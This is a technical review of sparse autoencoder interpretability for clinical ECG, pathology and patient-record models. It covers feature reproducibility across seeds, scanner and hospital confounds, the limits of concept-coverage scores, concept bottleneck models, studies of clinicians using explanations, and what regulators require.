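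The rankings are also almost opposite, with 14 of the 15 pairs of encoders reversed. Activity concentrated in a few dimensions could explain this, since it would raise the overlap while leaving each SAE more ways to divide those dimensions. Comparing the overlap with that of random directions from the same part of the layer would test this explanation.

The feature scores may also be too low because Duan picks the 256 most active features separately for each seed. A feature that ranks 250th in one run and 270th in another is left out of the second set, so it can't be matched with its true counterpart. This matters most in the widest dictionary, where 256 features are only 1% of the total.

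*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* reports that 21% of layer 6 features in FlatASCEND, the model of patient records, recurred across three seeds with a similarity above 0.7. The share was 42% at the input layer and 20% at the last layer. The researchers therefore treat their named features as illustrations, presumably including the troponin feature that predicted death best.

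The FlatASCEND paper suggests that the share of features that return with another seed is lower than in a large language model (21% versus 30%) because FlatASCEND is small. That is doubtful, because Paulo and Belrose found that smaller models tend to share more features between seeds. An excess of features seems at least as likely an explanation, since the dictionary has 3,072 entries and the model's vocabulary has only 220 types of event. Even at the input layer, where many features respond to a single event, each run can split or duplicate the events differently.

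### What language models suggest about better training

The 30% comes from Paulo and Belrose's SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B. In the smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42%. When the researchers trained nine, an average of about 35% of each SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features had accurate descriptions, such as one for abbreviated place names in legal citations, so a feature can be easy to describe and still not return with another seed.

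Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the dictionary size instead of the seed. Adding certain features from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved the smaller one's reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information that the larger one captured. They also trained an SAE on the feature directions of another SAE and found that many features broke down into combinations of simpler ones, so even a larger dictionary does not consist of indivisible units.

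Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely report how well features recur, which they measure as the average similarity after Hungarian matching, ignoring signs. On Pythia-160M, SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features reached about 0.80. They chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is achievable but shouldn't be expected from an ordinary run.

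They also argue from a theorem. If an SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly with exactly k active features, and no two such combinations give the same activations, then every successful run must find the same dictionary, apart from order and scale. But the theorem needs suitable data. Its guarantee requires 940,800 examples for 16 features with three active, and impractically many for 6,144 features with 96 active. The ECG dictionaries also don't reconstruct the activations perfectly, as the theorem requires.

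In artificial data where the true features were known, Song and colleagues found that the size of the dictionary affected how closely two runs agreed. When an SAE had 160 features and the data had only 80, it recovered the true features with a similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The extra features gave each run several good ways to represent the same thing, so two runs could learn different ones.

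Common features also recurred more consistently than rare ones. In Pythia-160M, the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group of features and 0.96 for the most common. If ECG dictionaries behave the same way, features for rare diagnoses such as third-degree atrioventricular block will be the least reproducible.

The ECG scores look low compared with 0.80, particularly since Duan compared only the most active features. Short training may be part of the reason. Each of Duan's SAEs processed about 2 million examples, with many repeats, while Song and colleagues used 500 million tokens. Song and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found that features match better after longer training.

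Researchers disagree about which design is most reproducible. Song and colleagues favour a fixed number of active features, while Paulo and Belrose found that features overlapped more under an older design that penalises total activation. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Statistics from a single run predicted which features were stable with an AUROC of 0.869, so someone with only one dictionary could still identify the doubtful features.

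### Artefacts, or the same content divided differently

The features that fail to recur may be artefacts of the dictionary, or every run may find the same content but divide it differently among its features, as in the example with height and duration.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. The unstable features lay in a smaller region of the layer than the stable ones, and this region matched closely across runs. The researchers then built artificial data with 80 independent features and 20 that shared a single plane. The independent features returned in nearly every run, but those sharing a plane returned only about a quarter of the time. This shows that features can be unstable just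 because different runs divide the same content differently.

Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature. The region in GPT-2 also spans roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions by their measure, so two regions of that size would overlap considerably by chance. Removing unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Most unstable features therefore matter little individually, whichever interpretation is right.

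The stable features are harder to dismiss as artefacts. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the features' descriptions could still score well, as they did in Heap and colleagues' study.

Hu and colleagues recommend looking for whatever stays the same across seeds, which may be a subspace. For an ECG model, a stronger test of the two readings would compare feature activations in patients as well as feature directions. Researchers could take a QRS feature that disappeared and try to predict its activations in new patients from two or three features of the new dictionary. If the new dictionary only divides the same content differently, a few features should be enough. Using all of its features would prove little, because a dictionary that reconstructs the layer well can reproduce almost any direction in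 it.

A second test would erase the group of QRS features found with each seed and compare the effects on the diagnosis. If the groups are different divisions of the same content, erasing either one should have nearly the same effect, and that effect should be larger than that of erasing random directions that contain as much of the layer's variance. If the features are an artefact, erasing them should have no more effect than erasing the random directions. Duan's comparison of directions can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't test whether the shared subspace contains any particular measurement.

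### How a scanner or hospital becomes a feature

An SAE can learn a feature for the scanner that produced an image without scanner labels. Suppose half of the images come from a scanner that shifts the activations by 2 in one direction. This adds 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 to the layer's variance. A disease that affects 1% of patients and shifts the activations by 3 adds only 3² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.09. Representing the scanner therefore reduces the reconstruction error about eleven times as much as representing the disease. A stain that is darker in one laboratory could have the same effect, and so could mains hum in ECGs, which is 50 Hz in Germany and 60 Hz in the United States.

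If all the training images come from one scanner, the shift is constant and the SAE absorbs it into its learned constants. When the hospital buys another scanner, the new shift raises or lowers every feature that points partly in its direction, so a disease feature could become more active in all patients scanned on the new machine.

A feature that only identifies the hospital can pass a test for a clinical measurement. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of ECGs, and QRS durations average 90 ms at one and 105 ms at the other, with a standard deviation of 20 ms within each. The feature would have a correlation of 0.35 with QRS duration. A difference of just over 8 ms between the averages would be enough to reach Duan's pass mark of 0.20. Calculating the correlation within each hospital would reveal the mistake.

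### Masking scanner features in EXPOSE

In EXPOSE, Witte and colleagues tried to remove such features by setting those with the largest weights in their scanner classifier to zero. They trained the classifier for prostate cancer relapse on ScanA alone and tested it on both scanners and on four image sets with other differences in preparation or scanning, including thinner and thicker tissue sections. All the images come from their own collection in Hamburg, so the study does not test a move to another pathology centre.

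The table gives the AUROC for relapse within five years. The first column of results uses the original encoder without an SAE.

| Test images | Encoder | All features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanA | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| ScanB | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| ScanA.spot | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| ScanA.thin | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| ScanA.thick | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
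| ScanA.long | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |

Witte and colleagues conclude that masking improves robustness, but the gains are small. On the four unfamiliar sets, masking 3,500 features raised the average from the original encoder's 0.614 to 0.622. On thin sections, every SAE version did worse than the original encoder.

There was also no drop in performance to fix when the scanner changed. The original encoder's classifier, trained only on ScanA, did slightly better on ScanB. Performance fell mainly when the tissue preparation changed, and the researchers had not selected features to handle that change.

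Masking 3,500 features leaves only 340, so the improvement could come from a simpler classifier. Masking 3,500 random features and predicting relapse again would test this. Witte and colleagues show a random control for a different score, which compares how often neighbouring images share a relapse label with how often they share a scanner or preparation. Targeted masking raised that score, while random masking changed it little until about 1,000 features were gone. This supports their claim that the masked features contain information about how the images were made, but it doesn't show that removing this information improved the predictions.

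The best number to mask also differed, at 256 for the two familiar scanners and 3,500 for the unfamiliar sets. A hospital with new equipment would need patients with recorded outcomes to know which number to choose.

### The same coverage from different features

Coverage can change between hospitals, as it did when ECG-JEPA overtook CARDIAC-FM on MIMIC-IV-ECG. A score that stays the same can be more misleading, because researchers search for the best feature again in every new dictionary, so the score may come from a different feature. Suppose the best QRS feature in each of two seeds has a correlation of 0.34 with QRS duration, and the two features are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other is then only 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.12. Accessibility is identical in both runs, but the two features are mostly active in different patients.

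The measurements that pass may also change between seeds. At about 80% coverage, 39 of the 49 measurements pass in each seed. If a different 10 fail each time, only 19 pass in all three seeds.

A stricter score would count a measurement only if it passes with every seed and its best features match across seeds. This would need no new training, because Duan already has three dictionaries for every encoder, layer and width. To test a different hospital, researchers would keep the features chosen at the first one, which CADENCE did not do in its test on PTB-XL.

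## What a coverage score can and cannot support in clinical use

A hospital choosing an ECG model might treat a high coverage score as a reason to trust it. Duan does not make that claim for ECG-InterpBench, which does not establish clinical utility or patient outcomes and does not rank encoders by diagnostic performance. Duan and colleagues go further in CADENCE. They call their dictionary a foundation for trustworthy clinical AI, although they also warn that its features are not for clinical decisions. To get from coverage to trust, one needs three premises:

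1. The model represents the measurements that clinicians rely on.
2. It uses these measurements for the prediction in question.
3. A model that uses them makes fewer errors, or makes errors that clinicians can catch.

If all three are true, high coverage is a reason to trust the model more.

### Accurate on average, wrong in paced patients

Coverage is most informative about whether the model represents the measurements, but it is weak evidence even for that, because a feature needs only a weak correlation to pass. Probes on a whole layer score much higher, which is the best evidence that the information is usually there. But both probe scores and coverage are averages over patients, so they can hide a group in which the representation fails.

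Suppose a feature follows QRS duration perfectly except in patients with a pacemaker, which often widens the QRS complex. Among 1,000 patients, the 960 without a pacemaker have an average duration of 95 ms, with a standard deviation of 15 ms. The 40 paced patients average 160 ms, with a standard deviation of 20 ms, but the feature indicates 95 ms for all of them. Its correlation with duration across all 1,000 patients is still 0.74, far above the pass mark of 0.20, even though its readings for paced patients are too low by an average of 65 ms.

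*ReCAP* (2026) describes the same problem in medical images, where a concept that is reliable on average can be wrong for a patient with an unusual form of the disease. CADENCE found that paced ECGs activate much the same features as other ECGs with a wide QRS complex, but it compared average profiles, so it does not show whether the QRS duration is right for each patient with a pacemaker.

A hospital could manage a known gap by not using the model in paced patients, but someone first has to test the model on enough of these patients. In a group of 40, an unrelated feature would reach a correlation of at least 0.20, positive or negative, by chance about one time in five.

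### Full coverage and a hospital marker

Researchers compute coverage from the encoder before attaching a classifier. Two classifiers on the same frozen encoder therefore have the same coverage score, even if one relies on QRS duration and the other on which hospital made the recording.

Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of ECGs to a dataset. Heart failure affects 20% of the patients at hospital A, a referral centre, and 5% at hospital B. A classifier that only recognises hospital A's recorder predicts a higher risk for all of A's patients than for B's. Hospital A has 80% of the patients with heart failure and 46% of the others, so the classifier's AUROC is 0.67 on the combined data. Within either hospital it is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The encoder could have 100% coverage even though the classifier only uses the difference between recorders.

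In the EEG audit, erasing a decodable feature lowered performance in about three quarters of cases, which suggests that models often use what they encode. But that rate is across many models and tasks, so it doesn't show what this particular classifier does. Researchers would have to erase the measurements and the hospital marker in turn and compare the effects on its output. Reporting the AUROC separately for each hospital would expose this shortcut with less work and without access to the activations.

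### Low coverage and a useful prediction

Attia and colleagues trained a network to detect a weak left ventricle from an ECG, which human readers cannot do. If the network's coverage of standard measurements were only 20%, a hospital that required high coverage would reject a useful screening test.

Age is a similar case. Cardiologists do not normally read a patient's age from an ECG, yet the best single feature for age in CADENCE had an AUROC of 0.83. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that current cardiology knowledge limits the names they can give to features, so a sign nobody has described is hard to include in any inventory.

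The best defence is that high coverage would be a reason to trust a model more, while low coverage would only be a reason to test it more carefully, since a sign that nobody can name might also be a shortcut. That is reasonable, but it means coverage should not be a condition for using a model. Doctors can also catch this network's errors without knowing how it works, by using an ultrasound scan of the heart to check how well the ventricle pumps.

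For other diagnoses, knowing the model's measurements could help. If a network reports left bundle branch block because it represents the QRS duration as 140 ms, a cardiologist who measures 95 ms on the trace can dismiss the result. A coverage score doesn't provide the network's value for an individual patient. A probe could, but if durations have a standard deviation of 20 ms and the probe's correlation with them is 0.77, its error would exceed 25 ms in about one patient in 20. The cardiologist then couldn't tell whether the network or the probe was wrong.

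### Validation instead of explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to bring trust, transparency or less bias to decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve these goals, and caution against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

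Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to seven criticisms of explainable AI in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. According to them, Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations of a model's general behaviour but not of single cases, because users often can't judge whether an explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition. A coverage score describes general behaviour, so the objection to single-case explanations applies only when someone cites the score as a reason to believe one patient's diagnosis.

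Cinà and colleagues think the objection is strongest for images, where a doctor may see a kidney in a highlighted area that the network represents as something else. In patient records, an input such as a glucose value has a clear meaning. The QRS duration is more like the glucose value, provided that the feature really represents the duration. Cinà and colleagues also argue that developers should validate every model, but that explanations can help them discard an implausible one before a slow and expensive trial.

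Validation is more informative than a coverage score in all three cases above. It would show that the network for detecting a weak left ventricle works, and it would expose the hospital marker and the error in paced patients if researchers reported results separately for each hospital and patient group. It would not show why a model failed, but tests of the representation can help explain that.

### Models that are interpretable by design

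Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that researchers should build models that people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She points out that if an explanation matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original. An explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. A sparse autoencoder has this problem because it is a second model that only approximates the first, so anyone looking for a fault has to check both.

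Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. For example, American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. But these inputs are already meaningful variables, unlike the data in an ECG. Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, though she expects designers can build in some of it without losing accuracy.

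*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. For detecting a weak left ventricle, a natural first test would be a simple model based on the standard ECG measurements. If its AUROC came close to the network's 0.93, the case for the black box would be much weaker.

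Concept bottleneck models apply the idea of interpretability by design to named concepts. As Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, describe them, one network g predicts the concepts from the input x, and a simple predictor f computes the answer from those concepts alone:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

Suppose g gives a wide QRS complex a value of 0.9 and a notched R wave 0.2, and f computes the logit for left bundle branch block as 3 × wide + 2 × notch − 3. The logit is 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.52. A cardiologist who sees a clear notch can change the notch value from 0.2 to 1, which raises the probability to 0.85.

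This design guarantees the second premise, because the diagnosis can depend only on the concept values. But a concept's value may not measure what its name suggests. Tonmoy, Che and colleagues (2026) warn in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* that irrelevant parts of an image can determine the predicted concepts. They used rough outlines of the lesions to train the model to rely on plausible regions of the image, which improved its predictions of both the concepts and the diagnosis.

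A hospital marker can also pass through the bottleneck. If g scores a notch 0.95 at one hospital and 0.90 at the other, a cardiologist will read both as "notch present", but f can still use the difference to distinguish the hospitals. Training g and f together can encourage this. Training them separately does not, because g is then trained only to predict the concept.

### Audits for shortcuts and hypotheses

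The more modest case for testing representations doesn't depend on trust. Duan and colleagues suggest that researchers can use a dictionary to find confounded, shortcut or demographic features and to generate hypotheses about the heart. A feature found this way is useful if it helps researchers decide what to test next, even if its name turns out to be wrong.

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, looked for shortcuts in models that use hospital discharge notes to predict death within 30 days. Such a model can rely on note templates, separators and other formatting that reflects local habits instead of the patient's condition. Mu and Chen trained sparse autoencoders on two language models and had a third model label the features. If three separate runs all classified a feature as a formatting or de-identification artefact unrelated to mortality, they subtracted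 its contribution from the activations and retrained the later layers.

Suppressing artefact features raised ClinicalBERT's AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858 in the best configuration, but deleting the artefacts directly from the notes worked almost as well, at 0.855. Suppressing the features at layer 8 of Clinical-Longformer did not raise its AUROC. A control experiment on ClinicalBERT gives better evidence that the feature labels are meaningful, because suppressing artefact features improved the predictions, while suppressing the same number of mortality-related features made them worse.

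The main reason for removing local habits is to help a model work at other hospitals, but the study can't show whether suppression does this because all the notes came from one institution. Mu and Chen also note that no clinicians checked the labels and that some artefact features may contain valid clinical information. They describe the system as a research tool.

### Whether concept explanations help clinicians

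Experiments are needed to show whether clinicians catch more errors when they can see a model's concepts, and the evidence so far is limited. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave a concept bottleneck model to 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each doctor diagnosed ten images of skin lesions and could change the model's concepts, such as "plaque" or "scale". The model was 70% accurate on these images. Seven doctors made a total of 93 changes, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis.

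Across this experiment and a larger one with people playing blackjack, concept explanations brought people's choices closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy. People sometimes trusted the model when they shouldn't have. The dermatology experiment had no comparison group of doctors who saw only a diagnosis, because all the dermatologists could see the concepts.

Bogani and colleagues had such comparison groups, but their 705 participants were members of the public. In one experiment, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, some with help from a model that was right on eight emails out of ten. Accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with the model's answer alone and 83% with its concepts as well, although the last two did not differ significantly. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those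 who saw only its answer. This is the most direct support for the idea that concepts help people catch errors, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

In both experiments, the second of which used bird photographs, concepts helped only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively changed them. ECGs might meet these conditions because a cardiologist can check a QRS duration on the trace, but an unnamed feature with an activation of 6 would not meet them.

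Studies with clinicians are mostly too small to settle the question. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), eight kidney specialists were ten percentage points more accurate with the system's help, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.619). *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reports better results for a model that marks suspicious regions in photographs of the retina. Six ophthalmologists read the images in that study, and three of them were also authors.

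The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest study, which had 46 participants at six hospitals, the explanations seemed useful in 75% of cases. On prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated heatmap-style explanations poorly, while seven others reported better understanding and scoring with interactive concepts. These results are promising, but the studies differed in design, and explanations that clinicians find useful may not make them more accurate.

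Trusting an AI system can also make clinicians less accurate. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested 28 health professionals on breast cancer cases and found that high confidence scores from the AI increased trust but also led to overreliance and lower accuracy. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that correct AI advice raised dermatologists' accuracy by 3%, while incorrect advice lowered it by 7%.

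None of these studies showed clinicians a coverage score. A figure such as "80% of clinical concepts covered" could easily have the same effect as a high confidence score, especially since it looks like a measure of accuracy. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends comparing clinicians with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. A trial of coverage scores could follow that design and measure how often clinicians reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones.

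### What regulators ask for

Regulators focus on a device's purpose, data and performance. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved were black boxes, and it advises against requiring explanations for such models. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators issued transparency principles saying that manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and its logic when available. In its draft lifecycle guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, report performance for subgroups, and provide plans for monitoring the device in use.

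The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The new dates for the high-risk duties are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

None of these rules specifically requires evidence that a network represents clinical measurements internally. A manufacturer could include a coverage score as supporting material, but the score would not replace the performance results.

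### What to report with a coverage score

Researchers who only want to compare encoders need to publish the inventory, the threshold, the baselines and the variation between seeds. A hospital that wants to use the score to assess a particular model also needs subgroup results and an intervention on that model's own classifier. A usable report would include:

- **Inventory:** every concept on the list, including those that failed, with the source of its reference values and the share of missing values. Near-duplicates such as heart rate and the time between beats should count once.
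- **Threshold:** coverage at several pass marks, such as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the correlation for each concept. For measurements, the typical error in milliseconds or millivolts is more useful to a clinician.
- **Baselines:** the same search applied to single units, random directions and an untrained encoder of the same design.
- **Subgroups:** results for each hospital and type of recorder, and for patients in whom the measurement is likely to fail, such as those with pacemakers. The number of patients in each group should be next to the result.
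- **Intervention:** the change in the deployed classifier's output when researchers remove the measurement, compared with an edit of equal size in random directions. They should also report what happens to the other diagnoses.
- **Seeds:** the share of concepts that pass in every training run, and whether the same feature matches the concept each time.
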